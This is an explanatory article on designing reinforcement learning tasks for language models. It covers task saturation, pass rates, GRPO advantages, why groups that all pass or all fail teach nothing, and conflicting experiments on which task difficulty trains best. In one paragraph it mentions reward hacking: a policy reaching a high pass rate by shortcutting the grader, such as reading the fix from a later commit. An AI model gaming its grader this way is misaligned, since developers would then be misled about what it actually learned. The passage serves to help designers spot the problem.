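# Designing reinforcement learning tasks that stay useful as models improve

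## What an RL task is and what it means for one to saturate

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Training them with RL on problems with verifiable answers took off with OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe creating such problems as a key bottleneck for further progress.

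A model learns from a problem only while it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so each improvement in the model makes some problems too easy for it to learn from. These problems are usually called "saturated". People also call a test saturated when it has become so easy that it can no longer rank the best models.

### The training loop

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. The model computes the probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In RL the model is the *policy*, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define as a rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability to each possible next action.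 The model's text can include commands, such as "open this file" or "run this program", which other software carries out. Because tokens are picked at random, the same policy can attempt the same job twice and do different things, and RL depends on this variation.

Suppose a programmer maintains a small open-source library for handling dates. In one saved version of its code (a "commit"), the function that adds a year to a date crashes on 29 February. The repository (the folder that holds the code and its history) contains 41 tests, which are short programs that check whether the library behaves correctly. The test for 29 February fails and the other 40 pass.

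To turn this into a *task*, a designer writes a prompt with an objective ("adding a year to 29 February crashes; fix it") and adds a *grader*, which scores each attempt. The *environment* is where the attempt takes place: a copy of the repository at that commit, an operating system, and tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. One environment can hold many tasks. Barber and Denain found that a simulated spreadsheet program might support hundreds, while a coding environment more often contains just one, since setting up another repository is fairly cheap.

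Graders for coding tasks take some care to build. *CodeMidas* (2026), which describes a method for making tasks out of existing code, keeps the tests outside the environment until the attempt is over. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a typical scoring procedure. The grader starts a clean container (an isolated copy of a computer system), resets the repository to the right commit, applies the model's changes, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The *reward* is 1 if every test that used to fail now passes and every test that used to pass still does, and 0 otherwise. A model that fixes the leap-day crash but breaks one of the other 40 tests gets 0. If the container never started, *Li²SAO* drops the attempt from training rather than counting it as a failure, which seems right because the model didn't cause the problem.

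One complete attempt is a *rollout*. The training program usually collects a *group* of rollouts of the same task, say 16, and compares them. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each rollout against the average reward of its group. If 5 of the 16 attempts fix the bug, the average is about 0.31. The program then adjusts the weights to make the choices in the 5 successes more likely and the choices in the 11 failures less likely. This *update* changes the policy slightly, and the loop starts again.

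If all 16 attempts succeed, each attempt's reward equals the average, so none is reinforced over the others. The same is true if all 16 fail. Under pass/fail rewards, only a *mixed group*, with at least one success and one failure, provides a training signal.

### Pass rate and task saturation

The *pass rate*, *p*, is the probability that one rollout of a given policy solves the task under a given budget. The budget includes limits on response length, time, memory and processing power. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* do. If the policy fixes the leap-day bug 75% of the time, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%.

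Developers can only estimate *p* by running the policy repeatedly, and the estimates are noisier than many people assume. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, and found that a model's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they looked at.

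A training task is *saturated* when the policy solves it so reliably that it yields almost no mixed groups. Researchers use different thresholds. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) count a task as mastered as soon as every attempt in one group succeeds. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 rollouts per problem and called a problem saturated if more than 120 succeeded. They chose this threshold because they trained with groups of 16, and above that pass rate a group contains fewer than one failure on average.

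Kim and colleagues then tested how much training on such problems improves a small reasoning model, using the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. The model never failed on 2,455 of these, and failed between one and seven times on another 2,147. Ordinary RL on the 2,147 raised its average across five mathematics tests only from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training on 2,147 problems that it solved about half the time raised the average to 44.0%.

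*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less clear-cut result. The training set contained only MATH problems that a model had solved in all eight rollouts. GRPO on those problems still raised the average score of a model with 4 billion weights from 35.8 to 38.7 across eight tests, though a model with 1.7 billion gained less than a point. The larger model's gain came from two of the tests, both sets of competition problems, and its score on a science test fell. Eight successes out of eight is also fairly weak evidence of saturation, because a problem with a true pass rate of 92% gives that result about half the time. Some of these problems therefore probably still produced failures, and so signal, during training.

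*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained a model on a single mathematics problem. The model's accuracy on that problem levelled off before step 100, but its average test performance improved by another 3.4% between step 100 and step 1,540. This may be partly because the training program sampled 1,024 attempts at the problem in every step, so even very rare failures would have kept appearing. The result suggests that saturation is a matter of degree. The training signal weakens as *p* approaches 1, and how much remains depends on how many attempts the developer samples.

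A stalled training run doesn't prove saturation either. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that a second and third pass over the same 363 tasks brought no gain and then a decline. But the training reward also fell, and it would have stayed high if the model were solving every task. This looks more like overfitting, where a model adapts to quirks of the particular tasks at the expense of the general skill.

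### Benchmark saturation

A *benchmark* is a collection of tasks that people use to measure and compare models, without updating the models based on their scores. The leap-day bug could be part of a benchmark or a training set. To make a benchmark, someone could combine it with a few hundred similar bugs, run several models on all of them, and publish the percentage each model fixed.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are near its ceiling and too close together to separate reliably with statistics. If the scores are that close together but not near the ceiling, the paper calls this *stagnation*, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

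Training on a saturated task no longer changes the model, whereas people may keep reading a saturated benchmark after it has stopped giving them information. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of Qodo, a code review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at each coding problem and did not capture its gains on longer, more complex work. Anthropic also points out that a test at 100% is still useful because a later drop in the score is a sign that something has broken.

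Either kind of saturation can occur without the other. Suppose a model always fixes 300 of the 500 bugs in a benchmark and never fixes the other 200. Its score of 60% is far from the ceiling, and the benchmark may still distinguish it from a model that scores 50%. Yet all 500 tasks are useless for training that model, because none would ever produce a mixed group. Now suppose the five best models each solve every bug in a benchmark about 96% of the time. The benchmark can no longer rank them, but if its tasks were used for training in groups of 16, they would still produce mixed groups nearly half the time. A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so it doesn't show the pass rates on individual tasks, which are what matter for training.

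### Difficulty depends on the policy and the budget

*p* depends on the policy and the budget as well as on the task, so the leap-day bug has no fixed difficulty. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each of these factors matters.

They ran eight rollouts per problem and sorted problems into never solved (0 of 8), sometimes solved (1 to 7) and always solved (8 of 8). To compare policies, they took 15,470 mathematics problems that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had failed at least once. They gave the same problems to gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, with the same limit of 32,000 tokens per response. Changing only the policy moved 32.3% of the problems, about 5,000, into a different category.

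Next they kept gpt-oss-120b and changed only the response limit. The model never solved 33.1% of the problems at 16,000 tokens, but only 10.6% at 64,000. The longer limit alone therefore cut the share of never-solved problems by about two-thirds. The grader gives a zero to a response cut off at the limit, which shows only that the model didn't complete a solution within that budget.

Some of the 32.3% of problems that changed category between the two policies did so by luck. Eight rollouts are a small sample, and running the same policy again would also move some problems. As a rough indication, when Lu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b retry roughly 1,250 problems that it had failed eight times out of eight at the 16,000-token limit, it solved 9.5% of them at least once. The share that moved would probably also be lower across an ordinary corpus full of easy problems, because the experiment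 left out everything GPT-5-nano had already mastered. The result for the response limit is less likely to be luck, because resampling moves problems both into and out of the never-solved group, and that group's share fell by more than 22 percentage points.

For coding tasks, the budget includes the machine's computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks that agents carry out on the command line, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least resources. If installing the date library takes nine minutes of a ten-minute limit, the leap-day task will look hard because of the installation rather than the leap-year logic. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench dealt with this in version 4.0 by running the tasks with plenty of spare time, processing power and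 memory, and then choosing limits that did not affect the scores.

Saturation is therefore relative too. The leap-day task can be saturated for a large model and still be good training material for a small one. It can also saturate partway through a single run, because each update changes the policy but not the task. Li and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between a dataset's fixed difficulty and the learner's growing proficiency.

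### Saturating too early

Saturation can mean that training on a task has succeeded. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In a healthy run, accuracy climbs to the mid-nineties and flattens out. The guide treats that plateau as success and advises stopping there because further training "mostly buys noise".

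A task saturates *too early* if the policy stops learning from it before acquiring the skill the designer intended, or before the task has recovered its cost, which Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put at $200 to $2,000 per task. Suppose the designer of the leap-day task wanted a model that handles awkward calendar cases in general. After a few updates, the policy fixes the leap-day crash every time and has nothing more to learn from the task, but it still fails on a daylight-saving bug in a different library. The training reward is 1 whether or not the policy has learned the general skill, so the designer would have to test it on fresh bugs of the same kind.

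A pass rate near 1 can have at least three causes. The policy may have mastered the skill. It may have found a shortcut past the grader, known as reward hacking, such as looking up the fix in a later commit in the repository's history. Or the model may have seen the answer before RL began, which is a real possibility for any public repository whose corrected code is on the web. In that case, the task can be saturated before the first update.

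## Why tasks that are always solved or never solved teach nothing

Only mixed groups provide a training signal under pass/fail rewards. The reason is the *advantage*, the number that sets how strongly the training program raises or lowers the probability of a rollout's tokens.

### The GRPO advantage

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives the advantage of rollout *i* as

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

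where r_i is the rollout's reward. The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. With pass/fail rewards, a group of *G* rollouts with *k* successes has a mean of k/G and a standard deviation of √(k(G − k))/G. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage.

Suppose two of eight rollouts fix the leap-day bug. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

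If all eight rollouts succeed, each numerator is 1 − 1 = 0, and if all eight fail, each is 0 − 0 = 0. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so training software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and all eight advantages are exactly 0. Such a *unanimous* group still uses the compute of eight rollouts.

The same problem arises without GRPO's subtraction of the mean. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, can use the raw reward as the advantage, so eight successes do produce an update. But if the policy always succeeds, making some correct answers more likely only makes other correct answers less likely, and over many groups these updates average out to zero. If the policy always fails, every raw reward is zero and so is the update. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) showed that several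 popular algorithms, including these two, all push up some increasing function of the pass rate. They concluded that no refinement of such an algorithm can make progress when neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact size of the update for groups with both successes and failures. Each rollout has a direction in which the weights would move to make it more likely. GRPO subtracts the average direction of the failures from the average direction of the successes, then multiplies the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of eight, that multiplier is 0.50 with four successes and 0.33 with one.

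A lone success therefore still produces a fairly strong update, with an advantage of 2.65 compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. *SCOPE* (2026) notes that the squared advantages in a mixed group always add up to *G*, however uneven the split. As a task approaches saturation, the training signal shrinks mainly because mixed groups become rare.

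### How often a group is mixed

Rollouts of the same task are independent draws from the same policy. The chance that all *G* succeed is p^G, and the chance that all *G* fail is (1 − p)^G. Whatever is left over is the chance of a mixed group:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate *p* | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 99% | nearly 100% |
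| 0.70 | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 47% |

With groups of eight attempts, the chance that a group is mixed, containing both successes and failures, changes little at middling success rates and drops sharply near 0% and 100%. When a policy improves from 50% to 70% on a task, the developer loses about one mixed group in twenty. When it improves from 90% to 99%, the share of mixed groups falls from more than half to one in thirteen. The task teaches less at 99% than at 50% mostly because mixed groups are rarer, but those that remain also produce updates about 30% weaker, since most of them contain a single failure.

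Larger groups help with tasks that are almost always or almost never solved. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, and *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) includes a proof that larger groups yield informative updates more often. But going from 8 to 64 takes eight times as many rollouts, which makes the gain less impressive. Eight separate groups of eight attempting the task with the 2% pass rate would also include at least one mixed group 73% of the time.

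A policy with a 2% pass rate needs 50 rollouts on average to find one success, however the developer groups them. At a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1, no group size helps. Similarly, *The Variance of Thought* (2026) proves that on a problem the policy rarely solves, individual choices within an attempt that turn out much better than average are rare in proportion to the success rate.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so a developer has to apply it to each task in a dataset and average the results.

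Bay and Yearick calculated how often groups of attempts at the same problem would be unanimous, meaning all correct or all wrong. They used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with published results from 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, as would 17% of groups of 64. The model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never, and Bay and Yearick say that no group size would produce mixed results on this 11.2%. That is slightly too pessimistic, since a problem with a true pass rate of 99% has about an even chance of being solved in all 64 attempts, and a larger group could still include a failure.

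Training runs on real language models waste a similar share. In *Prompts Live on an Arc*, Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights using ordinary GRPO and groups of eight. Only 47% of the groups were mixed.

### The case for a 50% pass rate

Between these extremes, the signal is usually said to be strongest at *p* = 0.5. The usual argument for this starts from the variance of the reward.

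A pass/fail reward is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its average is *p*. Its variance is the average squared distance from that average. Successes lie 1 − p above the average and failures lie *p* below it, which gives

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance of a pass/fail reward is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is zero when the model always fails or always passes, and it peaks at 0.25 when the pass rate is 0.5. It falls to 0.21 at a pass rate of 0.7, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99.

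Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, connect this variance to learning speed:

1. For a small training step, the expected improvement is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, which is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.
2. They split that squared length into two factors: how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its weights, and the average squared advantage.
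3. If the advantage is simply the reward minus the mean, its average square is p(1 − p).

If the sensitivity is the same for every task, the possible improvement is greatest at *p* = 0.5. Baroian and Berger have to assume that the sensitivity is unrelated to the size of the advantage, and they leave out the division by the standard deviation. They present p(1 − p) as an upper bound, so a task with a 50% success rate has the highest limit on improvement but may not reach it.

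*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression in a different way. It considers training that maximizes reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the initial policy. The ideal policy for this objective has a known formula, so its distance from the initial policy can be calculated. Measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, this distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the pass rate. At pass rates of 0 and 1 the distance is zero, because no reweighting of the policy's existing answers would earn more reward.

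This bound holds only approximately, and only when the penalty is strong compared with the reward. With β = 1 and a pass rate of 0.9, the exact expression in the same paper gives a distance of 0.035, which is below the bound's minimum of 0.045. *DeepSeekMath* used a much weaker penalty, with β = 0.04. At that setting, the exact distance is 11.8 for a task with a 50% pass rate and 20.8 for a task with a 4% pass rate. The second distance is larger because the ideal policy under a weak penalty solves nearly everything, so a policy that starts at 4% has further to go. However, the distance from the ideal policy is a poor guide to how fast training will cover it.

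*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) adds four measures that all peak at a 50% pass rate: the unpredictability of the reward, the chance of a mixed group, the squared size of the advantages (again without the division), and the number of success–failure pairs in a group. Four successes and four failures make 16 pairs, while one success and seven failures make 7.

These four arguments overlap too heavily to count as separate. Each one uses a measure of how evenly a group splits between successes and failures, and treats the two alike, so a peak in the middle is close to guaranteed. Zhu and colleagues caution that 50% is "not a global curriculum optimum".

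### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) objects that the variance argument uses raw rewards, whereas GRPO divides by their standard deviation. For a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the variance, p(1 − p), by it leaves √(p(1 − p)), which falls much more slowly as p moves away from 1/2.

They also repeat Bae and colleagues' calculation with the divided rewards. The main term becomes 1/(2β²), which is the same for every pass rate strictly between 0 and 1, so in their account the sweet spot widens from a single pass rate to the whole interval. This calculation also relies on a strong penalty, and the terms it leaves out grow without limit as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1, where the claim is most surprising.

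In practice groups are small, which undoes much of the widening. The table below shows the average size of an update as a percentage of its size at *p* = 0.5. It uses Bay and Yearick's formulas for a simplified policy in which a single adjustable number sets the pass rate of each task.

| Pass rate *p* | Without the division | With it, very large groups | With it, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 28% | 11% |
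| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 84% | 92% | 89% |
| 0.90 | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 20% | 6% |

Dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge the update from a lopsided group, but it has no effect when every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. With eight rollouts, most groups are unanimous in this way on tasks with solve rates near 0% or 100%. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 rollouts to produce 95% of the large-group update on a task with a 50% solve rate, and 69 rollouts on a task with a 5% solve rate.

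The curve still peaks at 50% in every column. Okonkwo and colleagues challenge even that by measuring progress differently. Raising a pass rate from 0.50 to 0.60 and raising one from 0.90 to 0.99 are similar gains in percentage points, but it takes far fewer attempts to tell 0.90 from 0.99 than 0.50 from 0.60. The Fisher–Rao distance measures the gap between two pass rates by how easy they are to tell apart. On this scale, a pass rate p is a point on a quarter circle, at the angle arcsin √p. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 covers about 6 degrees, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 covers about 13.

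Okonkwo and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update pushes every task along this arc with nearly equal strength, except near each end, where the push fades to zero. Larger groups bring it closer to uniform. If a perfectly uniform push has strength 1, the minimum strength for pass rates between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.51 with groups of four, 0.70 with groups of eight, and 0.94 with groups of 32. With groups of eight, the strength is at most 0.93 at any pass rate.

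Davis and Recht had already identified the reason. REINFORCE maximizes the pass rate *p*, whereas GRPO with very large groups maximizes 2 arcsin √p. Under GRPO, a gain of one percentage point therefore counts more than twice as much on a task at 95% as on one at 50%. Davis and Recht found no reason to prefer this scale to the plain pass rate.

### What remains of the 50% rule

The finding that GRPO gives a uniform push in suitable coordinates is limited, because any algorithm that climbs some function of the pass rate does the same when progress is measured by that function, at least with very large groups. Okonkwo and colleagues show in an appendix that if GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, the natural coordinate is *p* itself. The uniform push describes what GRPO optimizes, but it doesn't establish that a task at 90% teaches as much as one at 50%.

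The 50% rule applies again even if the developer's goal is a higher average pass rate, provided training moves every task the same number of degrees along the arc. One degree adds about 1.7 percentage points at *p* = 0.5, about 1 point at 0.9, and a third of a point at 0.99, so tasks with pass rates near 50% raise the average most.

The best pass rate is different if the developer wants at least one success in *k* attempts, which is pass@k. Okonkwo and colleagues show that a degree of movement then raises pass@k most at a pass rate of 1/(2k), or 12.5% for pass@4. Under these assumptions, a 50% pass rate is the right target for pass@1 but too easy for someone who plans to sample several answers and keep the best.

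The peak is also broad. With groups of eight attempts, a task the model solves 70% of the time still gives 84% to 89% of the largest average update, depending on whether the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. By symmetry, the same is true at 30%. A developer therefore gains much less from moving tasks from 70% to 50% than from replacing tasks at 99%.

The developer also can't know *p* exactly. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a predicted success probability near 50% doesn't mean the question's real pass rate is near 50%. A predictor may also give 50% when it can't distinguish a trivial question from an impossible one, and neither would produce a mixed group. *Goldilocks RL* therefore trains its predictor on how much the rewards in a group vary.

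The largest gap in all these arguments is that they cover only the size of an update on one task. What the model learns also depends on how its successes differ from its failures, and on whether the lesson carries over to other tasks. Okonkwo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such transfer. If the only solution to the leap-day task involves a new way of testing calendar code, one rare success could teach the model more than many routine ones, though it could also be a lucky guess.

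Baroian and Berger warn that a policy trained only on tasks with a success rate near 50% could forget how to solve easy ones, and that hard tasks might never become learnable if nobody samples them. In their own experiments, reusing tasks near 50% gave faster early gains but no lasting advantage over the baseline. Experiments are needed to determine which difficulties help most over a whole training run.

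### A simulation with 6,000 tasks

Bay and Yearick simulated how the signal changes as tasks become easier. They created 6,000 artificial tasks, each with its own one-number policy, and drew the starting pass rates from the Big-Math data. They trained for 150 steps with groups of eight attempts, using three methods: GRPO; its variant Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation; and DAPO, which replaces groups whose attempts all pass or all fail with new samples.

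As the policies mastered their tasks, the share of groups without a signal rose steadily towards 100%. The formula for unanimous groups predicted this share at every step with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Successful training on a fixed set of tasks therefore leaves less and less signal to learn from.

In the simulation, 17.0% of GRPO's total gradient came from extreme tasks, those with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without the division, the share was 14.3%. At the group size developers commonly use, the division therefore shifts only a few percent of the training signal towards the extremes. For very large groups, the formulas give a much wider gap on the Big-Math data, 24.7% with the division and 13.9% without it.

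The effect looked bigger on the hardest tasks. The quarter with the lowest starting pass rates reached an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Part of that gap may come from GRPO's larger steps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is never above 0.5 for pass/fail rewards, so this at least doubles every update at a given learning rate.

These results are weak evidence about language models. Each simulated task had a separate policy, so learning one task could neither help nor harm another, and success was a weighted coin flip. The close match with the formula mostly confirms that the math is right for the situation it describes.

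Bay and Yearick compared the formula with one real run, using the published training log of DAPO. The share of problems that the model always solved rose and then levelled off below 100%. A curve based on the formula fitted this fairly well (R² = 0.92), but a generic levelling-off curve fitted better (R² = 0.98). The log supports the general pattern of a shrinking signal, but we can't tell from it whether the formula captures how fast a real model masters its tasks.

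## Which difficulty produces the most learning

The argument for a 50% pass rate is about the size of one update on one task. A developer choosing training data cares more about how the model performs at the end of a run, mostly on tasks it never trained on. Several groups have measured this by training separate copies of a model on easy, medium and hard problems, and their results conflict.

### Two experiments with opposite results

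In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which problems to choose when the budget covers only a tenth of a dataset. Each model attempted every GSM8K training problem five times. The researchers ranked the problems by success rate and trained separate copies of each model on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth from the middle and a random tenth. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with one problem per step.

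The table shows the percentage-point gain in test accuracy and the share of training steps with a mixed group. Qwen3-14B is an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B was much weaker on these problems at the start.

| Training set | Qwen3-14B: gain | Mixed groups | Llama-3.1-8B: gain | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 8.3 | 8% | 36.5 | 21% |
| Middle tenth | 24.3 | 19% | 39.4 | 42% |
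| Random tenth | 34.9 | 18% | 39.4 | 39% |
| Hardest tenth | 39.4 | 30% | 40.3 | 55% |

Training on the hardest tenth of problems also produced the largest gains for two other models and on a second task, tracking swapped objects, though a tenth of that task's problems was only about 12. Pikus and his co-authors attribute this to hard problems continuing to produce mixed groups, in which some attempts succeed and others fail, while models soon succeed on every attempt at easy problems. Across models and training sets, the share of mixed groups accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in gains (R² = 0.66).

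That explains why the easiest problems did so badly, but not why the random tenth beat the middle tenth on GSM8K by 2.8 to 10.5 points for all three main models, even though it produced slightly fewer mixed groups. The hardest tenth beat the random one by only 1.1 to 4.7 points. So the experiment is strong evidence against training on very easy problems and fairly weak evidence that hard ones beat a mixture. A test on 15 much harder competition questions adds little, because the model trained on hard problems got only one more question right than the untrained model.

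*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a different order. The study trained two mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. It classed a problem as easy if all eight rollouts succeeded, hard if none did, and medium otherwise. Of the three groups, medium problems gave the largest gains, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and hard ones gave the least. Training on easy and medium problems together worked best, and adding the hard problems to complete the full dataset made the results worse.

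A finer comparison in the same study suggests where problems become too hard to help reliably. The training set started with problems the model had solved at least once in two attempts, then expanded to those it had solved at least once in four, and then in eight. Adding these harder problems almost always improved performance. With problems the model had failed to solve in two, four or eight attempts, results varied across models and tests.

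### What "hard" meant in each experiment

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the definition of "hard". Pikus and colleagues took the hardest tenth of a fairly easy dataset. Their models succeeded less than 25% of the time on 343 to 409 of 1,000 sampled GSM8K problems, so each problem in the hardest tenth would have had at most one success in five attempts. This filter is loose, because a problem with a true pass rate of 13% fails all five attempts about half the time.

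During training, these hard sets produced mixed groups, with both successes and failures, in 30% to 40% of steps. A problem with a 5% pass rate produces mixed groups of eight about as often. Many of Pikus and colleagues' hard problems would therefore have counted as medium after eight rollouts, or after a few updates.

In the other study, the model had failed all eight attempts at each hard problem. The study excluded problems whose rollouts always had the same result, so the model should still have solved the hard ones occasionally. But training on such rare successes can harm the model as well as waste compute. The study trained a model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each category. Training on easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems helped too, but many sharply reduced accuracy, sometimes to below its starting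 level.

The successes on the harmful problems were often flukes. For one geometry question, the model wrote only the final answer, 40, and the grader gave it full marks. Another question asked for the cost of 14 days of pills, which is $574, but the answer key listed the cost of one day, $41, so only a wrong solution could earn the reward.

Lucky guesses make up a larger share of successes when real solutions are rare. If a model guesses the right answer 1% of the time and solves the problem properly 50% of the time, about one success in 50 is a guess. If it solves the problem properly only 1% of the time, half of its successes are guesses. GRPO also strongly reinforces a lone success in a group of attempts, even if it was a guess.

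Training length seems to explain less. In Pikus and colleagues' runs, the hardest set was already ahead by step 300. The model trained on one problem per step, so by then it had seen fewer than half of the 747 problems in each set. Most of the easy problems were saturated from the start, rather than through repetition.

### Coverage and forgetting

Those comparisons mostly score single attempts. Training on hard problems looks better when measured by pass@k with a large *k*. This measure, often called coverage, shows how many problems a model can solve at least once in *k* attempts.

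Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on MATH. They removed the problems that a fully trained model still couldn't solve and split the rest by pass rate. Training on the hard subset barely raised the reward, even on the hard problems. After 512 steps, training on easy problems had lowered pass@128 by 1.8 to 4.7 points on all three sets of mathematics problems they tested, and training on the full dataset had lowered it by 0.9 to 5.1 points. Training on hard problems had changed it by +1.1, −0.9 and +0.2 points.

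Training on hard problems mostly prevented a loss of coverage. The gains are small, and the +0.2 is about one problem in a set of 500.

The results changed when Nguyen and colleagues continued the hard-only run to 2,048 steps. Pass@128 rose steadily on problems that the original model had never solved, but it fell on the test sets as a whole because the model was forgetting how to solve easier problems. Some of the rise would have happened without learning, since another 128 attempts by the original model would solve a few problems it had missed. But training on the full dataset produced a much smaller rise, so at least part of the hard-only gain seems to come from learning.

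They saw the same pattern in a toy experiment where they controlled everything the model had learned beforehand. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits far more common than others, then trained it further with GRPO on mostly rare digits. Pass@k rose at first and later fell as errors on the common digits increased. A digit classifier is very different from a language model, but the experiment shows that forgetting alone can produce this rise and fall.

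Competitive programming offers weak evidence of the same trade-off. In *DRIVE*, a Tencent study, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on its hardest problems. Its score on recent LeetCode contests fell from 57.8% to 55.0%, while its score on the harder Codeforces contests rose from 11.5% to 14.2%. The tests had only 32 and 33 problems, so each change amounts to less than one problem.

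### Why easier tasks pull ahead

Ordinary RL on a mixture of tasks also tends to favour the easier ones. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, studied this at Meta with models of 7 to 35 billion weights. They tracked each task by its log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at a pass rate of 50% and about −2.9 at 5%. They then summarized a stretch of training with one equation:

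log-odds after = Λ + ν × (log-odds before) + noise

Λ is the improvement that all tasks share. If ν is 1, every task's log-odds rise by the same amount. If ν is above 1, easier tasks gain more than harder ones.

When they used Dr. GRPO to train a model to fix software bugs, ν was 1.23. If Λ is 1, the success rate on a task rises from 50% to 73% whatever the value of ν. A 5% success rate rises to 12.5% if ν is 1, but only to 6.8% if ν is 1.23.

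Dr. GRPO updates the model most on tasks with a 50% pass rate. Most of the bugs had pass rates below that, so the easier ones were closer to the peak. These easier bugs were ones the model sometimes solved, not saturated problems like those that did badly in Pikus and colleagues' experiment.

This also affects how much extra attempts help. The chance of failing in all *k* attempts, averaged over tasks, falls roughly as k^(−b). Training with Dr. GRPO lowered *b* from 0.39 to 0.34, so extra attempts helped less. A version of the algorithm that made its strongest updates on tasks with a pass rate of one-third kept *b* at 0.39.

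On programming contests, Decugis and colleagues got the best pass@100 from methods that gave the most weight to tasks with pass rates between 25% and 40%. Okonkwo and colleagues' formula, 1/(2k), would set the target pass rate for pass@100 at 0.5%. The formula assumes a developer can move any task equally far along the scale Okonkwo and colleagues use. But the signal from very hard tasks depends on a handful of successes, and Decugis and colleagues found that with a fixed focus on such tasks, noise makes up a growing share of each update as training goes on.

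Their most important result for task design may be that training on some tasks improved performance on others. The model's pass rate rose from 44% to 77% on bug-fixing tasks it never trained on, and from 44% to 74% on those it did. Late in training, it also did as well on tasks it was seeing for the first time as on tasks it had already practised. Most of the improvement on any one task therefore came from training on other tasks. This weakens any argument for picking training tasks by how much their own pass rates can rise, because it matters more whether a task teaches something that other tasks need.

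### Unlocking tasks that the model never solves

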